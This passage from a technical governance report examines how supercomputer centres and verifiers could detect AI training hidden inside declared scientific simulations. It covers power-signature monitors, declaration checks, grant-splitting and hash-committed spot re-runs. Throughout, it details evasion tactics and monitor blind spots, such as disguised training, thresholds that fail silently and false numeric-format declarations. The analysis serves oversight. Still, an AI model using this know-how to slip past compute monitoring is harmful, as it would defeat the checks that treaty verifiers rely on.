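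That was false. The first centre warned the others, and a second found mining under the same account. Both centres froze the accounts of his whole research group. His university then found that he had also mined another currency, Litecoin, on its own machines.

The researcher mined about 78 bitcoins at an estimated cost of more than $152,000. They were worth only $8,000 to $10,000, according to CoinDesk's *US Government Bans Researcher for Supercomputer Bitcoin Mining* (2014). Investigators found too little evidence of unauthorised access to prosecute him, but he agreed to a voluntary exclusion and community service.

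His case shows that a disguise can be worth using even when it wastes most of the computing time, because somebody else pays for that time. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, $152,000 would now buy 76,000 hours on an H100, enough for about 1.1 × 10^23 training operations at 40% of the chip's peak 16-bit speed. This is well above the draft treaty's monitoring threshold.

Other insiders have done the same:

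- In Australia, a contractor who looked after data and software at the national science agency, CSIRO, mined about A$9,400 of cryptocurrency on its servers and supercomputers. CSIRO noticed that its systems were seriously impaired and called the police. The Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020) puts the cost at A$76,000 or more. The court gave him a 15-month sentence to serve in the community.
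- At a Russian nuclear weapons centre in Sarov, three employees began mining in May 2017 on unused work computers, according to Meduza's *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies* (2019). The centre caught them after they connected a supercomputer that was normally offline to the internet, as Nextgov's *Russian Nuclear Scientists Were Arrested for Using a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin* (2018) reports. One got three years and three months in a penal colony, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019).
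- At Harvard, someone set up a mining operation for dogecoin on a research cluster in 2014. It used so much of the cluster that staff described its consumption as "significant resources" in an email quoted by The Harvard Crimson. The person lost access to the university's research computers.

By contrast, outsiders carried out the May 2020 attacks on European supercomputers. They used stolen logins to mine the cryptocurrency Monero and hit nearly a dozen research machines and data centres, according to INCIBE's *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020). Infosecurity Magazine reported that the University of Edinburgh took its Archer supercomputer offline and had to replace every password after a break-in that investigators thought might be related.

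None of these cases involved AI training, and they include only people who got caught. They show that a scientist may lie about a job when questioned, and that centres can catch insiders without a special detector. In both the NSF and Sarov cases, a network connection revealed the mining, but that clue may be weaker for training. Miners have to keep exchanging small amounts of data with the currency's network. A training run on one machine needs outside connections only to bring in data and take out the finished weights, and scientists routinely move large files too.

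### Identifying programs from a rack's power

The NSF mining case was one reason Copos and Peisert looked for a way to recognise programs by their electricity use. They did the work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory between 2015 and 2017 and published it in 2020. They put a single sensor on the electricity supply to a rack of 36 CPU-only nodes and took 120 readings a second.

Copos and Peisert chose twelve small programs that imitate common scientific codes and ran each one 50 times. They cut the readings into two-second windows and gave groups of four windows to a random forest, the same kind of classifier that Rahman and Tajdari later used. Two programs finished too quickly to classify. The results for the other ten varied widely:

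| Program | Share of its runs recognised | Share of its identifications that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Three larger programs, including a plasma simulation | 100% | 100% |
| An equation solver (LU) | 100% | 89% |
| A multigrid solver (MG) | 55% | 100% |
| A sorting program (IS) | 100% | 17% |
| A conjugate gradient solver (CG) | 3% | 50% |

The method worked best on programs that used a lot of power or had a distinctive rhythm, which are also the programs a centre would most want to check. To imitate a busy rack, Copos and Peisert added together recordings of different programs. The method still recognised one of the larger programs about 93% of the time when ten others were added, but accuracy fell for most programs, and false identifications increased more than missed ones.

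The method could identify only programs it had examples of. Copos and Peisert did not think this was a serious problem, because 10 to 50 programs typically do 60% to 80% of the work at a research centre. However, they gave each program the same input every time, and Jain and colleagues later found that a small MILC run and a large one used power quite differently. Copos and Peisert also left out anyone trying to avoid detection.

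Kimpson's signature check and Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers have since applied similar ideas to individual GPUs, where the signals are clearer. Gargiulo and Kulp also tested their classifiers against disguises. The older method still has an advantage for a research centre because it needs only one sensor per rack.

### Training split across several grants

One or more tenants could also spread a training run over several grants. This is a form of compute structuring, which means dividing or altering computing work to avoid a rule, much as someone might split a bank transfer to stay under a reporting limit. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) considers runs that pass half-trained weights from one job to the next, runs that train in several places at once, and masking, such as making training look like a weather or physics simulation.

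Their detection method has two stages. In the first, each provider checks a job against thresholds for total operations, operations per second and data traffic between nodes. The provider labels the job "training" if it exceeds all three or if the customer declares it as training, "potentially training" if it exceeds one or two, and "non-training" if it exceeds none.

In the second stage, the provider or a central body adds up each customer's "potentially training" jobs. It counts jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged a lot of data. If the combined operations or speed exceed a limit, someone inspects the customer's work.

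Seferis and Fist argue that masking cannot defeat this method, because an evader can add fake activity but cannot remove the operations that training needs. Falsely claiming that a workload is a simulation does not change the label the method gives it. This is a strength, but it means the method would also flag a great many honest simulations.

Seferis and Fist suggest a first-stage limit of 10^24 total operations when the legal threshold is 10^26, a ratio of one to a hundred. The same ratio would put the limit for the draft treaty's ban at 10^22. At peak 16-bit speed, 150 Frontier nodes would reach 10^22 operations in about 12 hours. Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms because they expect to deal with only a few cloud providers and very rich customers. A research centre has many customers, and most of them are there to run large simulations.

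The centre would need a way to clear honest jobs. If it simply believed its scientists, it would label hidden training "non-training", and the second stage would leave that training out of the total. Suppose a group split a training run of 10^24 operations equally between five centres. The total would reach 10^24 only if all five labelled their part correctly. If each had an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance of catching the run would be about 59%.

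If the central body lowered its limit for the combined total to 6 × 10^23, three correct labels would be enough to trigger an investigation, and the chance of one would rise to 99%. But the five labels would not be independent, because a disguise that worked at one centre would probably work at the others. Seferis and Fist did not test their method on real jobs, so there are no measured error rates to use instead.

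The method also requires knowing which jobs belong together. Holding several grants is not suspicious in itself. One 2026 nuclear physics project, for example, has time on the Frontier, Aurora and Polaris supercomputers. INCITE names the lead scientist and usually the collaborators on each award, so a central body could easily add up one team's grants. It would be harder to connect scientists who applied separately and hid their collaboration.

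A group could train one model using grants from centres that are far apart. Rahman used a simulator fitted to published experiments to model training across small sites joined by 100-megabit internet connections, with methods that exchange updates less often and compress them. With 16 chips at each site, two sites kept about 80% of the efficiency of a single cluster, and seven kept about 60%. A group that used its grants one after another would avoid this loss of efficiency, since it would only have to copy the weights from one centre to the next.

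### When the centre is complicit

If only the tenant is dishonest, the verifier can draw on everything the centre can see. Centres have their own reasons to stop misuse, and in the NSF and CSIRO cases they raised the alarm themselves. The verifier could ask the centre to open files, freeze accounts or explain why a project used so many hours for so few results.

A complicit centre could supply false logs and vouch for the tenant. Heim and colleagues raise a similar problem with cloud providers that belong to an AI company or work closely with one, and argue that such a company should not escape the rules by treating its computing as internal. The same principle would have to cover a national laboratory that trained models for its own government.

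A complicit centre could also offer far more computing time than any tenant is likely to win. INCITE allocates up to 60% of the available time on the Energy Department's largest machines, and the second programme allocates 10% to 30%. That leaves at least 10%, which the facilities' directors can grant at their own discretion. A tenth of Frontier for a year would provide about 1.8 × 10^25 training operations at 40% of peak, enough to pass the EU threshold without using either programme's share.

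Reaching 10^26 would mean taking time from projects that outside reviewers had already approved. The scientists on those projects know how many hours they were granted and would have reason to complain if their jobs never ran. A smaller diversion might only lengthen the queue, which scientists on a busy supercomputer are used to.

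## Declarations that measurements can contradict

If a scientist declares a job only as "simulation", measurements can contradict almost nothing in the declaration, because almost any set of readings fits some simulation. Simulations may draw steady or fluctuating power, fill a chip's memory or leave it nearly empty, and run for minutes or months. A declaration of "500 million steps of a million-atom protein system in GROMACS, on one four-GPU node" (GROMACS is a widely used molecular dynamics program) implies a run time, an amount of memory and a quantity of output, all of which the verifier can check.

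### What to declare

| Item | What the verifier can predict from it | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Code, version and main libraries | Speed and electrical pattern of each step | A step rate or pattern unlike earlier runs of that version |
| Problem size | Memory use and time per step | Memory readings; the number of atoms or cells in a restart file |
| Number and length of steps | Total work | The simulated time that the restart files have reached |
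| Chips and clock settings | Speed and power draw | Meters that show other chips busy, or these chips drawing too much power |
| Numeric format | Speed on that chip; which arithmetic units are busy | Hardware counters; a run too fast for the declared format |
| Expected run time | When the chips should fall idle | Chips that stay busy for longer |
| Output volume | Data written to storage | Storage records that show far too little or too much |

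The centre knows the chips and the dates, and the scientist knows most of the rest. INCITE already asks applicants for the program, libraries, machine, storage and dates, so the main additions would be problem size, number of steps and numeric format. If the job also trains a machine-learning model, the declaration should list that work separately.

A simulation's workload depends on details beyond its size and duration. *GROMACS Unplugged* (2025), by Afzal, Kahler and colleagues, compares GPUs on six simulations of 20,248 to 1,066,628 atoms. The smallest uses steps of one femtosecond and most of the others use two, so a declared "100 nanoseconds" could mean 100 million steps or 50 million. The smallest also writes to disk unusually often, which can't be inferred from its size. Raising the GPU's clock speed made the small simulations faster but hardly affected the large ones.

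The software version can also change the run time. *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* (Doijade, Alekseenko and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of passing data between chips, using a 360,000-atom simulation on eight H100s. The simulation covered 779 nanoseconds a day with the established method and 910 with the new one. If an operator declared the slower version and ran the faster one, about 14% of the chip time would be free for something else.

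A false declaration of numeric format can matter more. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) tested scientific programs on Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*. Their figures imply that the molecular dynamics program LAMMPS ran about 2.6 times as fast in 32-bit as in 64-bit on the B300. Someone who ran this job in 32-bit but declared it as 64-bit could therefore account for more than twice the time it needed. The effect depends on the chip and the program. GROMACS, which mostly uses 32-bit numbers, ran equally fast on both chips, while the main part of a 64-bit quantum calculation was 16 times slower on the B300.

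### Whether the steps explain the machine time

For many simulations the expected run time is

t = N × S / R

where N is the number of atoms or grid cells, S is the number of steps and R is how many atom-steps or cell-steps the machine completes each second. *Node-Level Performance and Energy Characterization of Flagship Science Applications on SuperMUC-NG* measured about 4 × 10^8 atom-steps a second for GROMACS on one four-GPU node, at every size from 250,000 to 11 million atoms. The million-atom job with 500 million steps should therefore take about 14.5 days on that node. R does not always stay constant. LAMMPS got much faster up to about 400,000 atoms before its speed levelled off, so the verifier needs a benchmark of similar size.

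A climate model shows how the check would work on a large machine. Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, ran the model ICON with grid cells about 1.25 kilometres across. They used GH200 chips, which combine an ordinary processor with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. They planned to simulate 13 months with this set-up. The atmosphere moves in 10-second steps, so 13 months, or about 396 days, takes 3.4 million steps. Their measured speeds give these run times:

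| Chips | Simulated days per day | Time for 13 months | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 32.7 | 12.1 days | 24,800 |
| 8,192 | 91.8 | 4.3 days | 35,300 |
| 20,480 | 145.7 | 2.7 days | 55,700 |

The same scientific work takes more than twice as many chip-hours on the largest number of chips as on the smallest, because the chips spend more of their time waiting for one another. A verifier who knew only the total chip-hours could not tell whether that total was reasonable.

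Suppose a centre declares this run on 2,048 chips, and a trustworthy meter shows them busy for 16 days. The declared steps account for 12.1 days, or 76% of the machine time. The other 3.9 days come to about 191,000 chip-hours, enough for 2.7 × 10^23 training operations at 40% of an H100's peak 16-bit speed. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban using that many operations to train an existing model further, but not to train a new one.

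The centre might have an innocent explanation, but saving the model's state is not a good one because it takes too little time. One full set of restart files is about 17.5 terabytes, which the machine could write in under a minute and a half at the speed Klocke and colleagues measured for the ocean part. Thirteen monthly saves would take about 18 minutes, or three hours if writing were ten times slower.

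Slow chips are more plausible. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) describes a study in which the speed of supposedly identical GPUs varied by 8% on average and 22% at most, excluding outliers, which were up to 1.5 times slower than the median. A 22% delay would stretch the run to 14.8 days, still short of 16. But if a single outlier held up all the other GPUs, the run could take 18 days. The verifier could test for this, because a slow GPU tends to stay slow. Software faults can cause much longer delays. Doijade and colleagues saw a simulation run up to 50 times slower when two program threads competed for the same processor core.

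The benchmark may also overstate the speed of a real run. It covered only three simulated hours, which takes about five and a half minutes on 2,048 chips, and left out startup time. A production run may crash and have to repeat some steps. The verifier could instead time the first day of the real job, but if hidden training were already running, the measurement would include the delay it caused.

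An overlong run is therefore a reason to ask questions rather than proof of a violation. Baker and colleagues warn that if a verifier assumes efficient work, honest but inefficient users may be unable to account for all their chip time. They suggest helping those users speed up their programs.

The verifier also has to decide how much unexplained time to accept, and a tolerance that is safe for one job can be far too loose for a whole machine. On 20,480 chips running all year, 8% of the chip time would be enough for about 2 × 10^25 training operations at 40% of peak. Even 1% would be enough for 2.6 × 10^24, if an evader could use such scattered time effectively.

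An evader could avoid the mismatch by declaring more steps than the simulation ran. It would then need restart files and results for steps that never happened, and the verifier could examine these or try to reproduce them.

Baker and colleagues list three signs of large undeclared use of chips. The declared work looks needlessly slow, the chips use more power than that work needs, or their detailed physical signals differ from what the work should produce. A signature check tests for the third sign.

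### The signature check

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe an inspector who reviews the code on some chips while measuring their power draw, which gives a baseline for approved work. The inspector then needs only to check that later power readings stay close to that baseline. They were doubtful about classifying work from power or data traffic without such a baseline, because a state might be willing to make its training 20% slower to escape detection.

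Kimpson tested the idea in November 2026 on one Nvidia H200. A current sensor on the chip's power cable took about 200,000 readings a second, and the recordings add up to 23.4 hours. The declared work was a small language model with 168 million weights, which either read prompts, generated text or sat idle. The check works in four steps:

1. It cuts recordings of the declared work into five-second windows and computes 25 features of each, such as how the current varies over time. None of the features depends on the overall size of the current.
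2. It fits an isolation forest to these windows. This is a collection of decision trees that split the data at random values. A window unlike the recorded ones usually ends up alone after only a few splits, which gives it a high score.
3. It scores separate recordings of declared work from another day, and sets a threshold that 95% of those windows stay below.
4. During monitoring it scores a new window every second. An alarm starts when three of five successive windows are above the threshold, and ends after five in a row below it.

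The forest needed just under an hour of recordings, and the threshold needed about half an hour more. Neither set of recordings included any of the training examples that a classifier would need.

Kimpson then tried five ways of disguising training. In one, training alternated with the declared inference, and in another the two ran side by side. The other three varied the timing of the training steps, padded the training or lowered the chip's power limit. The check flagged every window in which training ran beside inference, and at least 99.9% of the windows for each of the other four disguises.

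Kimpson tested the check as a continuous monitor on one day of recordings. The recordings included 188 scored episodes, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, in which training alternated with inference. Kimpson counted all 188 as caught, including 47 in which an alarm was already on at the start. The median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated text for only about 28 minutes. The monitor raised no false alarms during text generation, though the true rate could still be as high as about six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every eight hours would be a problem on a big machine, since 1,000 chips would raise about 120 an hour. A large training run should set off alarms on many chips together, so a verifier could perhaps ignore isolated ones, but Kimpson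 did not test this.

The margin between declared work and hidden training was also thin. The threshold was 0.629, and the hardest hidden run never scored below 0.658. Different calibration recordings could have raised the threshold to 0.641.

### Loud and silent failures

The recordings of declared work, called the reference, are the weak point of the check. They come from the operator's own chip, and the check uses them both to fit the forest and to set the threshold. Kimpson changed each part in turn.

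| Reference | Hidden training | Declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes caught | One alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
| Idle time missing from both parts | Caught, but often during an alarm that was already on | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Idle time used to set the threshold but not to fit the forest | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | Silent |
| Training present in either part | Some or all of it missed | No extra alarms | Silent |

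If nobody recorded the chip while it was idle, the monitor flags idle time as undeclared work and raises alarms almost constantly. An obvious failure like this is annoying but safe, because the verifier can see that something is wrong and make a better recording.

The silent failure in the third row can happen without any dishonesty. The forest was trained only on examples of text generation, so it gave idle time very high scores. The threshold had to rise to 0.786 to let idle time through, which put it above the score of every window in which training ran beside inference. The monitor therefore flagged none of those windows, and its output looked the same as that of a working monitor that had found no training.

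Training in the reference recordings has a similar effect. It raises the threshold if it is in the part used to set the threshold, and it makes the check treat training as normal if it is in the part used to fit the forest. The check completely missed the hardest hidden run when training made up only about 5% of the threshold recordings, so the recordings must contain almost no training.

### Making the reference trustworthy

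Kimpson recommends that the verifier watch the recordings being made, under conditions in which the operator cannot train. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem: before comparing a warhead with a template, they have to establish that the template is a real warhead. For a scientific code, an inspector could review the program and its inputs, then watch the centre run it on chips that nobody else can use.

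The recordings should also cover several sessions, because a verifier who recorded everything in one visit could expect many false alarms later. Kimpson fitted small references to about four minutes of text generation from a single day. These references flagged 29% of the text generation recorded on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run.

Before relying on the monitor, the verifier should test it on declared work that is new to it, which can reveal gaps in the reference. The verifier should also deliberately run some training and check whether the monitor flags it. This control would have immediately exposed the silent failure caused by idle time, because the working monitor flagged all the openly run training and the one that had silently failed flagged 0.17% of it.

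The control has to resemble the declared work about as closely as a good disguise would. For a simulation, that means training that shares a chip with the declared code. Ordinary training is not a sufficient control, because it looks so unlike the declared work that the monitor can catch it and still miss a disguised run. When the threshold recordings contained just enough training to hide the run that was hardest to detect, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training.

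### What the experiment leaves open

An alarm from this check means that the work was undeclared, but doesn't show whether it was training. Hidden training, open training and work unrelated to AI all scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so a higher score is not evidence of training.

Kimpson used one GPU and a model thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. None of the declared work was a simulation. The disguises did not adapt to the check, and they did not include the diluted training of a small add-on, which had caused the most trouble for earlier classifiers. The results for training alongside inference come from recordings made while Kimpson was developing the method. Only the false alarm results and the episodes on the test day come from data set aside until the end.

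Kimpson also did not test how the reference grows as an operator declares more kinds of work. A company that serves one language model could declare three activities, as in the experiment, but a research centre would have to declare hundreds of jobs.

### Whether scientific codes can be recorded fully enough

The first reason for recording is that a simulation repeats its time steps. ICON on 2,048 chips takes about 3.3 atmosphere steps a second, so a five-second window would contain about 16. An hour of recording would contain nearly 12,000, along with most of the model's regular routines.

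Repeated runs are also fairly consistent. In *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs*, Afzal, Li and Panzlaff (2026) ran the molecular dynamics programs GROMACS and AMBER three times in each configuration on four kinds of GPU, and their measurements mostly varied by less than 5%. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026) reports that the run time of one part of a simulation code varied by only about 0.1% to 0.6% between nodes of the same machine. These figures are for speed and average power, and the finer patterns that Kimpson's check uses may be less stable.

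The verifier would not need a separate check for each program, since Kimpson fitted a single forest to three quite different activities. If the verifier forgot to include an activity, the resulting failure would usually be easy to notice.

The case against this is that the same program can use a chip in different ways. According to *Node-Level Performance and Energy Characterization of Flagship Science Applications on SuperMUC-NG*, a simulation's energy efficiency can change with problem size because the program spends a different share of its time in each part. Afzal, Li and Panzlaff found that power also depends on the chip and its clock setting. One program can therefore need many recordings. If each of INCITE's 75 projects for 2026 used only five configurations, the verifier would have to record 375 configurations, each in several sessions.

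Software changes would make some of those recordings out of date. In *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers*, switching between compilers released two and a half years apart typically changed the run time by 0.4%, and by 3.2% at most. Zand and colleagues saw a much bigger effect in AI inference, where a development version of the software took 2.1 times as long to begin answering as the standard release on two machines with identical B300s. Scientists also keep bringing new work. Jain and colleagues observe that profiles of well-known programs are easy to collect but give an administrator little help with an unfamiliar job.

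Long simulations can also enter phases that an early recording misses. A galaxy model may spend more time on gravity as matter clumps together, and a program may save its results only once a day. Each new phase could cause an alarm. The verifier could add the phase to the reference, but a broader reference would probably also accept more kinds of hidden work, and Kimpson's margin was already small with three activities.

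A complete library of recordings for a busy research centre therefore looks unrealistic. Recording the largest jobs one by one seems more manageable, since each runs for a long time with known inputs. The verifier could witness the first hours of each large job, return when the job enters a new phase, and use the run-time check for smaller jobs. Nobody appears to have tried this with a production simulation code.

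Honest simulations that train a force field as they run would still be hard to check. Their reference recordings would have to include some training, which made the check miss some training in Kimpson's experiment. When full training of the small language model made up 7% of the recordings used to fit the forest, the check missed another run of full training but still caught all the training of a small add-on. Fitting a force field might look different enough from language-model training for the check to keep working, but the verifier would have to test that on each code.

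## Spot checks that re-run part of the declared simulation

An operator who declares simulation steps that never ran has to supply restart files for them. A verifier can test those files by rerunning the steps between one restart file and the next and checking whether they produce the recorded result. Rerunning the whole simulation would take as much computing as the original, so the verifier would check a random sample.

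In 2026, Cankaya proposed such a procedure for AI workloads in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

### Commit first, then choose

For a simulation, the procedure would go like this:

1. The operator calculates a hash of the program, the inputs and every restart and output file, and sends each hash to the verifier as soon as the file exists. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. It doesn't reveal the contents, but nobody can in practice make a different file with the same hash, so the operator can't swap the file later.
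2. The verifier picks segments at random. A segment is the stretch of simulation between two successive restart files.
3. The operator hands over the files for those segments, and the verifier checks that they match the hashes.
4. A machine that the verifier trusts loads the first restart file and runs the declared steps.
5. The verifier compares the result with the second restart file.

The operator has to commit before the verifier chooses. Otherwise it could run only the chosen segments honestly and invent the rest.

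Cankaya treats a missing file, or one that doesn't match its hash, as an outright failure by the operator. A re-run that gives a different result is harder to interpret. The work may not have been what the operator claimed, someone may have recorded a setting wrongly, or a chip may have made an error. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree beforehand how they will investigate a mismatch. Otherwise, a cheating operator can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, or the verifier may assume the operator cheated whenever a malfunction occurs.

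Finding a trusted machine could be difficult for the largest simulations. The kilometre-scale climate run described earlier used at least 2,048 chips and had restart files of 17.5 terabytes, while Cankaya imagines a checking facility as small as three server racks. The verifier could instead borrow chips it does not trust, giving them the inputs but not the recorded result, so that they cannot copy it. A small trusted device would then compare their output with the recorded result. On a supercomputer, the verifier would have to cut the borrowed chips off from the operator's storage, which contains that result.

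### How many checks are enough

Suppose that a fraction f of the segments is false. One random check misses the false segments with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| False share of segments | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
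| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For a 95% chance of finding a false share f, the number of checks n is roughly 3 divided by f. This number doesn't depend on the size of the machine, so finding a 1% false share takes 299 checks on a small cluster or a huge one, but 1% of a huge machine can do much more training.

An evader who faked 5% of the simulation on 1,600 H100s and trained at 40% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed would need about a year to perform 10^24 training operations. Just over one check a week would give the verifier a 95% chance of exposing this over that year. In the climate example, which used 20,480 chips, 1% of a year's chip time was enough for 2.6 × 10^24 operations. The verifier would need nearly six checks a week to have the same chance of exposing an evader who faked only that 1%.

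The formula assumes that the operator can't predict or influence which segments are chosen, and that every segment represents the same amount of chip time. If some are longer, the verifier should choose segments with probability proportional to their chip-hours. Otherwise, an evader could put all the false work into a few long segments.

The formula also assumes that every false segment fails its check and every honest one passes. If a check catches a false segment only half the time, f becomes f/2, and finding a 1% false share takes 598 checks instead of 299. If honest segments failed 0.5% of the time, an honest operator would have a 78% chance of failing at least one of 299 checks. The verifier therefore needs a comparison that honest simulations almost always pass, which is hard because many simulations give different results when re-run.

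### Why an honest re-run can differ

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. The documentation of OpenMD, a molecular dynamics program, gives the example of adding 10^30, −10^30 and 1. Adding the first two numbers gives 0, and adding 1 then gives a total of 1. If the program adds −10^30 and 1 first, rounding may lose the 1 and make the total 0.

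A parallel program adds up numbers from many processors, often in whatever order they arrive. Because of this, two simulations of turbulence in a fusion plasma can start from identical set-ups and end with different results, as *Reproducibility, accuracy and performance of the Feltor code and library* (2018) describes. AI training has the same problem, and Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) note in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* that its sensitivity to the order of operations is sometimes extreme.

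The first difference is usually tiny, but molecules and weather are chaotic, so it grows roughly exponentially. In 64-bit arithmetic, an error of one part in 10^16 becomes as large as the quantity itself after about 53 doublings. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding errors start larger, so this takes only about 23 doublings.

In *same initial velocities vs. -reprod* (2019), a mailing-list discussion, GROMACS developer Mark Abraham wrote that after a few picoseconds a repeated run is equivalent to one that started with different velocities. With steps of two femtoseconds, a picosecond is only 500 steps, and the million-atom job in the earlier example has 500 million. If the verifier re-ran an honest segment of a million steps, the atoms would end up in quite different places than in the original run, and neither result would be wrong.

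Two results that differ by a single bit have completely different hashes, so the verifier can't use hashes to check whether results are close. To allow that comparison, the operator would have to keep the full result files, not just their hashes.

### Simulations that repeat exactly

Some programs can avoid the problem by fixing the order of additions or by using arithmetic in which the order doesn't matter. *HTMPC* (2024) describes a fluid simulation code with an optional mode that adds fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point and always give the same total. Feltor gets identical results with accumulators that keep enough digits to avoid rounding differences. The molecular dynamics program AMBER also adds forces in fixed precision, according to *mdrun -rerun does not reproduce itself*, another GROMACS mailing-list discussion.

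GROMACS has a reproducible mode that tries to switch off everything that varies between runs. *Same starting structure but different trajectories* (Hess, 2010) explains that this mode slows the program down and works only with the same input, system, program file and command line. The operator also has to turn it on for the original run. By default, GROMACS moves work between processors during a run to keep them equally busy, which changes the order in which numbers are added. The GROMACS manual page *Managing long simulations* warns that a run done in several parts will therefore differ from the same run done in one. This matters for spot checks because they always start partway through a run.

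Restart files can also be incomplete. In *Exact checkpoint restarts are not exact in 2018 beta1*, Lindahl reported that a test version of GROMACS no longer gave identical results after an interruption, even in reproducible mode. The restart file had probably left out part of the program's state. A verifier should test whether each version of a program restarts exactly before treating a mismatch as suspicious.

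Cankaya argues that AI workloads can repeat exactly if the operator avoids operations whose order depends on timing and records the chip type, software versions, division of work between chips and batch sizes. A simulation would need a similar record. Volunteer-computing projects, which send pieces of a simulation to strangers' home computers, faced false results and rounding differences long before AI verification. In *Homogeneous Redundancy* (2005), Taufer, Anderson and colleagues proposed giving the same piece of a molecular simulation to several computers of matching type, so that honest results would be identical.

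A spot check is simple and strong when the program is exactly repeatable, because the verifier can re-run a segment of any length and compare one hash. Otherwise, the verifier needs a way to decide whether two different results are close enough.

### How climate modellers decide whether two runs agree

Climate modellers face this question whenever they change a compiler or move to a new computer. Altuntas, Baker and colleagues (2025) explain in *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* that identical results are often unattainable, so modellers check whether the new results are statistically distinguishable from the old ones. Climate scientists once did this for the Community Earth System Model (CESM), a widely used American model, by comparing simulations that typically covered 400 years and judging the differences.

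The ensemble consistency test replaced much of that work. Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *The ensemble consistency test*, describe the current version:

1. The modellers run the accepted version of the model a few hundred times, each time changing the starting temperatures by about 10^-14 of a degree. This set of runs is the ensemble.
2. After a few time steps, they average each output variable over the whole globe.
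3. They combine the variables into principal components, which are uncorrelated mixtures of the originals, and measure how much each component varies across the ensemble. This helps to catch odd combinations, such as heavy rain without clouds.
4. They run the new version three times. A component fails in one of these runs if it lies too many standard deviations from the ensemble's average.
5. The new version fails the test if at least three components each fail in at least two of the three runs.

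Nine time steps, or 4.5 hours of simulated time, are enough for CESM's atmosphere. Price-Broncucia and colleagues chose 12 steps, about two and a half hours, for another atmospheric model, MPAS-A. By then the tiny changes in temperature have spread to most variables, but chaos has not yet hidden the effect of a real change to the model.

*Nine time steps* (Milroy, Baker and colleagues, 2018) introduced the short version of the test. It used an ensemble of 350 runs and was set to wrongly reject 0.5% of valid results. The test rejected ten deliberate changes to the model's settings every time and passed results from different compilers. It also rejected 96.3% of results when bare glacier ice was made perfectly dark, a change that affected only 0.36% of the grid cells.

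One of their experiments resembles what an evader might do to save chip time. The model normally recalculates how the wind carries substances such as water vapour at every step of the air's motion, but Milroy and colleagues made it do so only once every nine steps. The nine-step test detected the change, while an older test based on yearly averages did not. A short comparison therefore seems better for a verifier than a long one, and it also uses less compute.

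The test can miss real changes. Milroy and colleagues changed the model so that land and ice north of 57 degrees reflected no sunlight, and the short test missed it because the runs began on 1 January, when that region is almost completely dark. *HECT* (2020) argues that the global averages discard information, which makes real changes harder to detect. Differences between computers can also cause an honestly declared simulation to fail. In earlier work on the Mira supercomputer, Milroy and colleagues found that CESM failed until they switched off an instruction that multiplies and adds in a single operation.

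### Turning the climate test into a spot check

The ensemble test compares two versions of a model, but a verifier wants to know whether one recorded run really happened. The operator has only one result for each segment, not three, so the test's pass rule would have to change.

The ensemble would also have to start from the operator's restart file. A nine-step run takes about a seventieth as much computing as a simulated year, mostly because starting the program takes so long. An ensemble of 350 runs therefore takes as much computing as five simulated years, and 299 checks, each with its own ensemble, would take as much as about 1,500 simulated years. The verifier would need a comparison that takes less computing, perhaps with fewer variables and a much smaller ensemble. Price-Broncucia and colleagues warn that small ensembles make the test less accurate, so someone would have to measure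 the test's error rates again.

A short comparison also covers very little of a segment. If restart files are a month apart, checking the first nine steps does not verify the rest of the month. An operator who knew the verifier would check only those steps would have little reason to run the others.

The verifier could instead ask for the state of the simulation at an unannounced moment and again nine steps later. The operator would have to send a hash of the first state too quickly to have started the simulation just for the check. The verifier would then be interrupting running jobs rather than auditing old files. For large jobs, it may be easier to require a program that gives exactly the same results on every run, where one exists.

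### Molecular dynamics has no ready-made equivalent

Molecular dynamics has a similar statistical standard but apparently no established counterpart to the nine-step test. *Possible inconsistency when mixing GROMACS 2023.1 and 2025.x for umbrella sampling workflows*, a discussion on the GROMACS forum, advises that different versions should give the same results on average, but not necessarily identical files. The documentation for TorchSim, a newer program, also prioritizes overall statistics over matching every step.

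*Testing for physical validity in molecular simulations* (Merz and Shirts, 2018) comes closest to providing a general test. Its tests check for unphysical behaviour, so they could expose a badly faked result. But they can't show that a particular simulation ran, because results from last year's simulation of the same protein would also pass.

A verifier could also check single frames, which are snapshots of all the atoms. GROMACS can recalculate the energy of a saved frame, and a user in *Rerun xtc file generates different potential energies compared to original data* found that the recalculated energies were almost identical to the originals when the frames were saved at full precision, but differed when the frames were compressed. This check takes little compute and would catch someone who invented the energies, but it does not show that one frame led to the next.

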